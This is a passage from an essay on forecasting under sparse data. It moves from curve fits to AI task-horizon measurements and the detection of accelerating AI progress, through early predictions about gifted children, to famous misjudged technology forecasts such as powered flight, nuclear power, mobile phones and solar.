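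A curve fitted to raw time horizons mostly follows the newest models, because their horizons are the longest. From September 2024, these horizons rose by roughly the same amount each month, as the middle of a logistic curve does. A fit to the logarithms of the horizons gives GPT-2 and the latest release equal weight.

Least squares is most reliable when the errors are of similar size at every point. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of about 2.2 either way. Errors that scale with the horizon like this favour fitting the logarithm of the horizon. One measurement with such a wide interval also does little to distinguish an exponential from a matching logistic curve, because the exponential is only twice as high at the logistic's midpoint.

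Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that such comparisons are unfair, because METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. Their curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two, and they tested it only on the data they had fitted it to. They write that "it is impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". They gave a later version, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but in the abstract they still describe their aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

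Because the data could not show whether growth would slow, they offered a reason to expect that it would. They treated a model's capability as the product of its basic ability and its skill at reasoning, which developers began to train for explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Each follows its own S-curve, with a fitted midpoint of November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. They also proved that a product of several evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each midpoint passes, and hardly at all after the last. On this account, growth continues only if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. This is a reasonable way to think about the problem, but the theorem does not show how likely such a breakthrough is.

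### Checking the fitted ceiling

Ge and colleagues did not print the ceiling of their simple S-curve, but it can be estimated from their other figures. The curve's mean squared error over 15 models is 27.4 squared minutes, for a total of 411, so the curve cannot miss any one model by more than √411, or about 20 minutes. It was therefore between 142 and 182 minutes when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. The ceiling is higher than the curve, so it is more than 142 minutes. The curve had already passed its midpoint, which is half the ceiling, so the ceiling is less than twice 182 minutes. The ceiling is therefore between 2.4 and 6.1 hours.

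Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the same month as the preprint. According to Lee, METR estimated the model's task horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Claude Mythos Preview later reached roughly 16 hours, although METR cautions that measurements at that level are noisy.

These measurements come from METR's larger task set, which raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the fitted curve's ceiling by the same percentage puts it at 9.4 hours at most. Both central estimates exceed that, but the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 does not. The curve is very probably wrong, though a single noisy result would not have been enough to reject it.

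METR's original exponential also forecast the February result poorly. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days, it would have grown from 162 minutes in November to about 3.6 hours by February, or 5.5 hours after the same adjustment. The actual result was 12 hours, more than double the adjusted forecast. Ge and colleagues' two-part model gave forecasts close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the February result is no reason to prefer one model over the other.

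The forecast's error is also consistent with a later plateau. A logistic curve with a ceiling sixteen times as high and a midpoint four doubling times later would fit the early models equally well. If each doubling takes seven months, that curve's midpoint would fall in October 2027.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper at the top of a list of premature forecasts of levelling off. Second are forecasts, made year after year, that growth in solar installations would stall, and third are repeated United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilize. The list contains only failures, but a prediction in 1965 that the airspeed record would soon level off would have been right.

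### How soon acceleration could become visible

An unexpectedly high measurement may be the first sign that the growth rate is rising. Many AI researchers expect AI progress to accelerate in this way if AI systems take over AI research, because each improvement would then speed up the next. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) calculates how long an observer would need to distinguish such acceleration from steady exponential growth.

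In the model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and each multiplies capability by the same factor. Under steady exponential growth, the average wait stays the same. Under acceleration, each improvement raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage, so the average wait gets shorter. The observer records the first *n* waits and then decides once between the two hypotheses, with at most a 5% chance of error whichever one is true.

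If each improvement adds a small amount ℓ to the logarithm of the arrival rate, the number she needs is approximately

*n* ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

The first few waits between improvements give almost no evidence of whether the rate of improvement is changing, because it has hardly changed yet. If each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate by ℓ, then after *k* improvements it has risen by *k*ℓ, and the evidence in the next wait is proportional to (*k*ℓ)². The total over *n* waits is therefore proportional to ℓ²*n*³. If ℓ is half as large, a forecaster needs about 59% more improvements to reach the same total.

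Li and colleagues illustrate this with growth that initially doubles capability about every 4.5 months. With their chosen strength of feedback, capability in the model becomes infinite after an average of 17 to 25 months, depending on the size of the improvements. Real capability could not become infinite, but the date shows roughly how much warning an observer gets.

| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Expected time to decide | Arrival rate by then, compared with the start | Expected time left |
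|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 1.7 times | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 11 times | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 89 times | 0.3 months |

An observer can detect acceleration much sooner when progress comes in many small improvements than when it comes in a few large ones. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer can't be confident that anything has changed until improvements are arriving eleven times as fast.

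Li and colleagues deliberately made her task easy. She sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives. She knows the initial rate and how strong any acceleration would be, and any acceleration starts with the first improvement she records. If she had to estimate the initial rate, their calculations suggest that she would need about 59% more improvements, though they have not proved this. If she did not know how strong the acceleration was, no fixed number of improvements would guarantee that she could detect it, because it could always be too weak to show in her data. They say that their dates are not forecasts, and that the size of an improvement has no direct counterpart in real data.

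A chart of model releases is a cruder record of the same improvements, so someone who watches only the chart can't do better than this observer. She could do better with other kinds of evidence, such as a laboratory's internal data. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that capabilities on Anthropic's own benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for other sources of uncertainty, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

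An interval that excludes 1 is good evidence that the rate on this index changed. But a comparison of two periods can't distinguish a single switch to faster exponential growth from ongoing acceleration, and the two lead to very different forecasts for 2036. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast by comparison.

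The apparent growth rate also depends on which models and tasks are measured. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview with no other change in the growth rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's records of real tasks inside the company. In those records, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied.

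The cause of the faster growth is also disputed, and it affects how long that growth can last. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it stressed that this number is very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not responsible. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. If spending is the main cause, the growth rate should fall back when budgets stop rising so fast, whereas feedback from using AI in research could keep raising it. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

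## Early predictions about individuals

A forecaster fitting a growth curve has at least a few years of data, but someone predicting a child's career may have only one test or one term's marks, and may be looking forty years ahead. Two such judgements became famous because they underestimated future Nobel laureates.

### A school report from 1949

When John Gurdon was 15, his biology master at Eton wrote of his hope of becoming a scientist that "on his present showing this is quite ridiculous" (Wellcome, *Sir John Gurdon, 1933-2025*, 2025). Gurdon later moved the nucleus of a tadpole's intestinal cell into a frog egg without a nucleus, and the egg grew into a frog. He shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for showing that specialised cells can return to an immature state.

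The master had taught Gurdon for one term. In *Sir John B. Gurdon*, an autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, Gurdon recalls coming bottom of the lowest class in a year group of 250. The school stopped his science lessons and gave him three years of Greek, Latin and a modern language instead.

The evidence was poor as well as scarce. According to the University of Cambridge (2012), the master complained in the report that Gurdon would not listen and insisted on working in his own way. This trait may help a researcher even though it is a drawback in a pupil, so school marks were an unreliable proxy for scientific promise. Gurdon told Smith (2000), in *Not a total waste of time*, that the master was notorious as one of the worst in the school, though he was recalling someone who had criticized him half a century earlier. A teacher had also misjudged Gurdon when he was eight. Asked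 to draw an orange, he began with the stalk by which it would hang from the tree. The teacher had wanted a circle and told his parents that he was mentally subnormal.

The master's forecast also made itself more likely to come true, because a boy with no science lessons rarely becomes a scientist. Gurdon became one through luck and family money. An Oxford admissions tutor who had too few students offered him a place on condition that he did not study classics, his uncle helped to arrange the admission, and his parents paid for a year of private biology lessons. A poorer boy with the same ability and the same report would probably have ended up in another career, and the master would have counted the forecast as correct.

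People remember this forecast because it failed so badly. Most boys who came last in biology probably did not become biologists, and a forecast that a child will never win a Nobel Prize is correct for almost everyone, much as a forecast of "no tornado" was correct on almost every day in 1884. The master should not have treated one term as conclusive, nor should the school have acted on his judgment.

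### Terman's search for gifted children

Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who popularised the IQ test in America, began looking for exceptionally intelligent Californian children in 1921. *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (Terman and Oden, 1947) describes the method. Each teacher in the middle grades named the three brightest pupils in the class, the youngest pupil, and the brightest pupil from the year before. These children took a group test, and those who did best took an individual test. Admission usually required an IQ of 140. Terman's assistants checked the method by testing every pupil in three schools, and found that it identified close to 90% of those who qualified. Picking the youngest child in the class worked slightly better than relying on the teacher's choice of the brightest.

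Terman's study eventually included 1,528 people. William Shockley and Luis Alvarez took the tests as children but did not get in, and both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) quotes Albert Hastorf, a later director of the study, as saying that nobody in the group won a Nobel or a Pulitzer.

The usual account is a little unfair to Terman. He never forecast that Shockley and Alvarez would achieve nothing, and Terman and Oden call the cut-off arbitrary and deny that it identified potential geniuses. But Terman named the project *Genetic Studies of Genius*. According to Stanford Magazine, he also believed that a 50-minute test measured an inborn ability that neither schooling nor hard work could change. That claim was much more confident than his data could support.

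*Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman from identifying future Nobelists* (Warne, Larsen and Clark, 2020) simulated Terman's search among 168,000 candidates. The model allowed for errors in the IQ scores and for a relationship between IQ and winning a Nobel. Terman was still unlikely to select either man, mainly because Nobel prizes are rare and his IQ threshold was high.

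The absence of laureates proves little, as a rough calculation shows. At a rate of two in 168,000, a random group of 1,528 children would include 0.018 laureates on average. Even if a high IQ made a Nobel twenty times as likely, the expected number would be only 0.36, and there would be a 70% chance of getting none.

### Regression to the mean

Even a useful test will miss most of the people who later excel. Suppose that scores at age ten have a correlation of 0.4 with some measure of success at age forty. A correlation of 1 would mean that early scores determined later ones exactly, and 0 would mean that they gave no help in a forecast of this kind. Put both measures on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that they follow a bivariate normal distribution, in which each measure has a bell curve and a straight line describes the average relationship between them. Then

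later score = 0.4 × early score + 0.917 × everything else

"Everything else" is an independent normal variable with a standard deviation of 1. It covers teachers, illnesses, changes of interest, luck and errors in the test. Its weight is √(1 − 0.4²), which keeps the standard deviation of the later score at 1. The early score accounts for 0.4², or 16%, of the variance in later scores.

A girl who just makes the early top 1% has a score of 2.33. Her expected later score is 0.4 times that, or 0.93, which would put her around the 82nd percentile. To reach the later top 1%, she needs another 1.40 from other factors, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Children with higher early scores have a better chance, and the average across the early top 1% is about 9%.

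In a population of 10,000, 100 children would be in the early top 1%, and about nine of them would be among the top 100 adults. The other 91 or so would come from the 9,900 children outside the early top 1%, because although each had less than a 1% chance, there were 99 times as many of them. A child in the early top 1% would still be nearly nine times as likely to reach the later top 1% as a child picked at random.

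The average score of the early top group falls from 2.67 to 1.07. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme ones when the two are imperfectly correlated. The children need not have got worse at anything, because extreme scorers tend to have been lucky as well as able, and the luck does not usually repeat. A biographer looking back from adulthood would find the same pattern, since the top 1% of adults had an average early score of only 1.07.

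The overlap depends on both the correlation and how rare the top group is. The table shows the share of the early top group that is also in the later top group of the same size.

| Correlation | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 9% | 3% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 19% | 9% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 38% | 26% |

With a correlation of 0.4, only 3% of the early top 0.1% stay there, but this is 29 times the base rate. The 27% in the first column is less than three times the base rate. Someone who wants to praise or disparage a test can therefore choose whether to quote the percentage or the multiple of the base rate. The exact values at the extremes depend on assuming a normal distribution, which real achievements may not follow.

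The writer Gwern uses base rates and regression to the mean to explain a similar disappointment, the lack of great achievers among former pupils of a New York elementary school where the average IQ was above 150.

### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), the report of the Fragile Families Challenge, tested whether a forecaster with thousands of facts about each child does better than one with a single score. It used data from a study that had followed American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. For 4,242 families, researchers had collected nearly 13,000 variables between the child's birth and age nine.

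The organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15. They released the outcomes for half of the families for training, kept three-eighths for the final test, and used the remaining eighth to score a leaderboard during the contest. Because teams could not see the final test data, they could not do well by fitting a complicated model to chance patterns in the data they had.

Valid predictions came from 160 teams. The organisers scored them with a version of *R*², the proportion by which a model reduces the squared error from predicting the training-data average for every family. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting that average. The last column below gives the correlation that would explain the same share of the variance.

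| Outcome at age 15 | Best *R*² on held-out data | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Family's material hardship | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Child's school grades | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Child's "grit" (perseverance) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Caregiver's job training | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Caregiver's layoff | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Even these figures slightly overstate the teams' accuracy, because each is the best of many attempts on the same test data. The organisers compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only slightly more accurate. The teams used very different methods, but they tended to make large errors on the same families.

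The forecasts covered only six years, from age nine to 15, so the long horizon cannot fully explain the errors. Some of the organisers and their colleagues later interviewed members of 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg et al., 2024) divides the error into two parts.

Irreducible error is the part of prediction error that would remain even if an analyst knew the best possible way to combine the recorded variables. Some of it comes from events after the last survey, such as the death of a parent when the child is twelve, and some from things the surveys never asked about or asked about too crudely. For example, a question about whether a father sees his child may not reveal much about how they get on.

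The other part is learning error, which arises because the analyst must use a limited sample to work out how to combine the variables. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables, so they faced an extreme form of the parameter uncertainty that makes a short ferry series hard to extrapolate. Data on more families would reduce learning error, but not the error caused by events such as the death of a parent.

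The interviews make this explanation plausible, but 40 families are too few to measure how much each source contributes. The poor results show that adding thousands of ordinary survey answers and more sophisticated algorithms was not enough to predict outcomes well. Better questions might have uncovered something important, so the results don't show that the four-variable model is the best anyone can do.

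### Young champions and adult champions

Güllich and colleagues (2025) go further in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science* of evidence on nearly 35,000 adult top performers in science, classical music, sport and chess. They conclude that exceptional young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. In chess, the world's top ten young players and its later top ten adults were nearly 90% different people. They report similar figures for international athletes, and for top school pupils and top university students.

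The observed turnover of 90% is about what a moderately useful predictor would produce at the top 1%. In the worked example, where early and adult success have a correlation of 0.4, 91% of the early top group are missing from the later one. High turnover therefore doesn't by itself show that early and adult success have different causes.

The same 10% overlap implies that early performance is a better guide when the top group is rarer. If the top group is one person in 10,000, a correlation of 0.4 gives an overlap of only 1%, and an overlap of 10% requires a correlation of about 0.7. The world's ten best chess players are an even smaller fraction of all players. The exact correlation is unreliable because it depends on how many people count as competitors and on the shape of the distribution, but an overlap of 10% among the very best is much more than chance would produce.

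An earlier review of sport by Güllich and colleagues (2023) found that about 89% of athletes who competed internationally at 16 or 17 did not do so as adults, and that 82% of international adults had not competed internationally at 16 or 17. A national federation that dropped everyone outside its junior team would therefore lose most of its future internationals. It would also be wrong to ignore the juniors, since about one in nine of them competed internationally as adults, which hardly any young athletes go on to do.

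The 2025 review also reports that, among adults at the highest levels, the most successful tended to have performed worse when young than those just below them. They had also progressed more slowly at first and practised a wider range of activities. The worked example cannot reproduce this reversal, and regression to the mean cannot explain it, because in a bivariate normal distribution with a positive correlation, better early scores go with better later scores even within the adult top 1%.

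Selection might make early success look harmful. Suppose a researcher studies the worked example's 10,000 people but can find records only for the 191 who reached the top 1% as children, as adults or both. Of the 100 who were in the top 1% as children, nine were also in the top 1% as adults. The other 91 were all in the top 1% as adults, because otherwise they would not be in her records. In this sample, early success seems to lower the chance of adult success, although it raised that chance in the full population. This is known as Berkson's paradox.

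A milder version could easily affect real data. A junior champion who becomes a good but not great adult athlete may keep a place in the national squad and so appear in a study, while a slow starter who would have reached the same level has probably quit the sport by 20. The study's good-but-not-great group then contains too many former prodigies.

The best reply is that Güllich and colleagues compared the best adults with adults a level below, rather than studying only champions. Selecting people purely by their adult level does not change the average early performance at each level, so it cannot reverse a positive relationship between early and adult performance. But this reply fails if early success also influences who stays in the sport long enough to join the lower group. Settling the question would require a study that follows a whole cohort of beginners, including those who quit, and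 until one exists, parents have little reason to hold a talented child back.

### Confidence without accuracy

People often make overconfident forecasts from weak evidence when they could give a modest probability instead. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains why, using his experience in the Israeli army in the 1950s.

Kahneman and his colleagues helped select candidates for officer training. In one exercise, eight soldiers who did not know each other had to carry a long log to a wall and get everyone over it without letting the log touch the ground or the wall. If it did, they had to start again. The evaluators watched who took charge, who sulked and who gave up, and they soon felt they knew which men would make good leaders.

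Every few months, feedback from the officer school showed that the evaluators' forecasts had been barely better than guesses. Yet when they watched the next group of candidates struggle with the log, they felt as sure as before. Kahneman called this the illusion of validity, because knowing that their forecasts were poor did not make the evaluators feel less sure, just as measuring two equal lines does not stop one from looking longer in an optical illusion.

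He attributes confidence to how well the available evidence fits together as a story. A man who takes command at the wall looks like a leader, and nothing the evaluators see that afternoon contradicts this. Their impression leaves out what they did not see, such as how he would cope with months of study or with subordinates who disliked him. A short observation can even produce more confidence than a long acquaintance, because it allows less time for inconsistent evidence to appear.

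The evaluators also made their forecasts as extreme as their impressions. If the correlation between the exercise and later performance was 0.1, they should have forecast that a soldier who seemed two standard deviations above average in the exercise would later perform only 0.2 standard deviations above average. Kahneman recommends correcting intuitive predictions in general this way, by starting from the average and moving towards the impression only as far as the correlation justifies.

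The evaluators received far more feedback than most long-run forecasters do, yet they remained confident. Experts on world events have often been overconfident too.

Kahneman later redesigned the army's interview for new recruits. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of how well a recruit would do. He told them instead to ask factual questions about six traits, one at a time, and to score each trait before moving on to the next. The sum of the six scores predicted later performance much better than the old interviews had, though still far from perfectly. To placate the interviewers, he also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall rating. This intuitive rating, made after they had collected the right information, was as accurate as the sum.

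### What early results do predict

No member of Terman's group won a Nobel Prize, but the group did unusually well. Stanford Magazine reports that two-thirds of them earned a bachelor's degree, about ten times the national rate. In 1954, the median salary of the group's white-collar men was $10,556, compared with about $5,800 for white-collar men nationally.

The test scores do not fully explain the children's later success. Terman and Oden record that a third of the children's fathers had graduated from college and that the average home contained 328 books. A forecaster can use a test score without knowing whether it reflects ability or a privileged home. But Terman also interfered with the results by writing letters of recommendation and helping several members of the group get into university, so some of them may have succeeded because he had selected them.

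Nautilus, a science magazine, points out that the successful and unsuccessful men in the group hardly differed in IQ. This is weaker evidence against the test than it seems, because Terman had already excluded almost everyone with a lower score. In the worked example, the correlation falls from 0.4 in the whole population to about 0.13 among people in the top 1% on the early measure. A correlation that weak is easy to miss in a sample of a few hundred people.

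Terman and Oden explain that Terman's tests were also too easy at the top for older children, so they had to correct some scores upwards, often by too little.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth avoided much of this problem by giving young adolescents the SAT, a university admissions test designed for students several years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report on more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, whom the researchers divided into quarters by score. More than 25 years later, the highest quarter was clearly ahead of the lowest in doctorates, patents, scientific and literary publications, and high incomes. These achievements are uncommon, since about 1% of Americans hold a patent and fewer than 2% have a doctorate. Early scores therefore helped predict adult success even among children whom most schools would simply have called gifted.

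Early scores are more useful for some decisions than for others. Suppose a foundation can pay for the education of 100 of the 10,000 children in the worked example. If it chooses them at random, it can expect to fund one of the children who will be in the top 100 as adults. If it uses the early scores, it can expect to fund nine. A school system that used the same scores to stop teaching science to the lower-scoring half would exclude about 12 of the top 100.

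## Early predictions about technologies

New technologies give forecasters little data, and the first examples may be nothing like the later ones. Four predictions about technology have become famous for being wrong, three of them far too low and one far too high.

### Powered flight, 1901–1903

Simon Newcomb, one of America's best-known astronomers, wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's* magazine, 1901) that a flying machine able to carry even one man from place to place would need "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He expected that a watchmaker would build the first successful machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

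Newcomb's main argument was geometrical. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to support twice as much weight. He concluded that the smallest machines would fly best. He pointed out that even the condor, the largest flier he knew of, weighed much less than a man.

The geometry is correct, but lift also depends on speed. It is roughly proportional to wing area times the square of the speed, so a machine twice as large can stay up by flying about 1.41 times as fast. If air resistance remains the same fraction of the weight, the engine then has to supply about 41% more power per kilogram of aircraft. Newcomb gave no engine measurements to show whether this was possible. He also assumed that the wing would be a thin sheet of metal as stiff as a board. The Wright brothers stretched cloth over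 a wooden frame, braced it with wire and fitted a petrol engine.

Nobody had yet flown a powered aircraft with a pilot, so Newcomb had no operating record to study, but he did have some relevant evidence. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 11 kg for roughly a kilometre, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him that year. Newcomb mentioned neither man. He compared flight with old problems such as squaring the circle, which people had also pursued for centuries without success. This was a poor reference class, because mathematicians had proved it impossible to square the circle, and no such proof existed for flight.

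The *New York Times* reasoned even more loosely. On 9 October 1903, just after Langley's full-sized machine had crashed on launch, an editorial argued from the time birds took to evolve that a working flying machine might take a million years or more, according to IFLScience. The writer added a condition, which people usually leave out, that inventors would first have to overcome the existing relation between the weight and strength of materials. On 10 December, after a second crash, the *Times* advised Langley to find a better use for his time, according to Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011). The crashes were only weak evidence that other inventors would fail, though they were good evidence against Langley's machine.

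The Wrights flew a week later. According to American Heritage, the longest of their four flights lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 they could stay up for half an hour. In a 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother in 1901, after their glider performed badly, that men would not fly for 50 years. In the autumn of 1901 they tested small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel, and the measurements gave them a much better basis for a forecast than their disappointment or Newcomb's geometry.

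Newcomb's reputation has suffered from some careless quotation. The remark that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant" has no known source, according to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes*. He did write that his demonstration of the impossibility of long flights was as complete as any physical demonstration could be, but not in the 1901 article. Today in Science History attributes that sentence to *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), a collection of his essays. By then the Wrights had already flown for half an hour, so it was no longer a prediction, though few people knew this before their public flights of 1908.

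Newcomb also limited the claim to known materials, machinery and forces. In October 1903 he had thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the 1906 version he called this only "not impossible", so he had become more doubtful after the Wrights succeeded. The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908) reports that he was still sceptical in September 1908.

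### Nuclear electricity after 1954

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that the next generation could expect household electricity "too cheap to meter". Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* traces the first printed report to the next day's *New York Times*.

Strauss did not say what would generate the electricity. Some supporters of nuclear power argue that he meant fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei, rather than fission, which splits heavy ones and powers every commercial reactor. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested that he had avoided naming fusion because the American fusion programme was still secret.

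Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined this claim in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter* and found nothing in Strauss's papers to support it. The staff's suggestions for the speech concerned fission. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), and he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he described fusion power as a very long-range prospect. The evidence that he meant fission is therefore much stronger. But Strauss had told the science writers that he was speaking for himself, and that a serious government body ought not to make predictions.

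No American company had yet run a commercial nuclear power station. Engineers could tell from experimental reactors and submarine designs that fission produced useful power, but not what a household would pay for it. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who heard the speech, expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within a decade that only hydroelectric power could compete.

The president of an Ohio electricity company called the idea a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If fuel accounts for a fifth of the bill, for example, free fuel would cut the bill by only a fifth, because the customer would still pay for power stations, cables and staff. If a nuclear station also costs more to build than a coal station, the customer may save nothing.

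"Too cheap to meter" can mean sold for a flat fee rather than free. Strauss compared electricity with water, which many households then bought this way because measuring their use was not worth the trouble. Nuclear power seems to suit a flat fee, since most of a station's cost is the same however much it produces. But if customers can use as much as they like on a cold evening, the company has to build more stations to supply them, so it still has a good reason to install meters.

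When American companies began ordering large reactors in the 1960s, they had only a few much smaller plants from which to estimate costs. The Congressional Budget Office calculated in 2008 that 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, about three times their original estimates, excluding interest. Forecasters cannot learn from a prototype how later safety rules, or delays on a building site with thousands of workers, will affect costs. Nuclear power was also one of the technologies whose cost rose in Farmer and Lafond's data.

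In 1954, Lewis Strauss said he expected his generation's children to have electricity "too cheap to meter" in their homes. He set no deadline, so the forecast can't be strictly scored, but those children are now old and their electricity is still metered.

### The mobile-phone forecast of the early 1980s

The consultancy McKinsey is usually said to have told the telephone company AT&T to expect about 900,000 mobile-phone users by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* dates the forecast to 1980 and says it concerned American subscribers, who turned out to number 109 million. The newsletter So What? dates it to the early 1980s and applies it to the whole world. Both accounts are retrospective, and McKinsey's original report does not appear to be public. The number may be genuine, but there isn't enough evidence of what it counted to quote it as McKinsey's exact prediction.

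If WatersTechnology is right, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 120. McKinsey would have expected about one American in 300 to have a mobile phone in 2000, when nearly four in ten had one. Arthur D. Little (1992), another consultancy, counted 7.5 million American subscribers in 1991, already over eight times the forecast for 2000. Almost 2 million of them had joined that year.

In 1980 the United States had no commercial cellular network, so McKinsey could not have extrapolated from American subscriber numbers. According to So What?, McKinsey's consultants pointed to bulky handsets, poor batteries, patchy coverage and high costs. Early mobile phones did have these problems. The first handheld model to go on sale in America cost nearly $4,000.

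If the consultants reasoned this way, their mistake was to treat the number of people who would want that phone as the market for all later ones. Most of the faults they listed were likely to shrink as sales grew. More subscribers pay for more masts, which improve coverage and attract further subscribers, while larger factories make cheaper handsets. *So What?* also credits prepaid phones, which let people without a regular income or a good credit record buy a few minutes at a time. A survey of businessmen in 1980 could not have measured demand among teenagers, whom nobody had yet thought of as customers.

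A better forecaster would have asked how many people might buy a mobile phone at $4,000, $400 and $40, and how soon phones might reach each price. She could still have been wrong by a factor of five, because it is hard to predict when prices will fall. But she would have seen that the number of buyers depended mainly on price, and would have had a reason to revise her forecast when handsets became cheaper.

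The usual story, in which AT&T believed the forecast and abandoned mobile phones, also leaves out that the US government was breaking up the company at the time. AT&T's local cellular businesses went to the new regional telephone companies in 1984, and AT&T paid more than $11 billion to return to the market ten years later. The forecast may have made AT&T less willing to fight for those businesses, but it was not the only reason AT&T lost them.

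### Two decades of solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, publishes the *World Energy Outlook* every year. By the 2000s it could draw on a long record of solar installations, but its projections for solar power were still much too low in edition after edition.

The main scenario in the 2011 *Outlook* had solar panels generating 740 terawatt-hours in 2035, up from 20 in 2009, which is growth of about 15% a year (pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011)). A German market research firm immediately said this was too low, and the world passed 740 terawatt-hours by about 2020. The main scenario in 2018 had annual solar installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018)). Installers added nearly eight times that much in 2025.

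Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, plotted all the IEA's solar projections and the actual installations on one chart. Actual installations rise steeply, while each projection starts near the actual level and then stays almost flat. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, reports that each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations and then assumed that installations would stay at about that level.

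The agency was therefore correcting the level but not the growth rate. Suppose yearly installations grow by 25% and a forecaster always expects them to stay at their current level. Her forecast for next year will be only 20% too low, but her forecast for ten years ahead will be too low by a factor of nine. If she updates only the starting point, the ten-year forecast she makes next year will be wrong by the same factor.

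The IEA kept forecasting that growth in solar installations would stop immediately, even after the same assumption had failed many times and while panels were getting cheaper. Growth has to slow eventually, so any one of these forecasts could have been right.

The IEA replies that these were never forecasts. *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020) states that none of its scenarios predicts what will happen. The main scenario in 2011 and 2018 assumed that governments would carry out the policies they had announced. If governments later adopted stronger policies, solar power could grow faster than in the scenario even if the agency's modelling contained no errors.

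This defence is partly right, since support for solar power did increase, but it does not explain why the agency's actual forecasts were also too low. *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision* (Gabbatiss, 2022) shows how much the IEA raised its shorter-range forecast of renewable energy growth. Much of the latest increase came from new policies after Russia invaded Ukraine, but commercial forecasts had also been too low before the invasion. According to PV Tech, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that yearly solar installations would peak at 120 to 125 gigawatts through 2024. They reached about 135 gigawatts in 2020, despite the pandemic.

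People may also treat a projection as a forecast even when it is labelled a scenario. The Energy Watch Group, a critic of the IEA, complained in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* that the agency's low figures encouraged investment in fossil fuels and nuclear power. That effect is hard to test, but an investor who wants one number for 2035 will probably take it from the main scenario.

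### Why famous failures cannot measure accuracy

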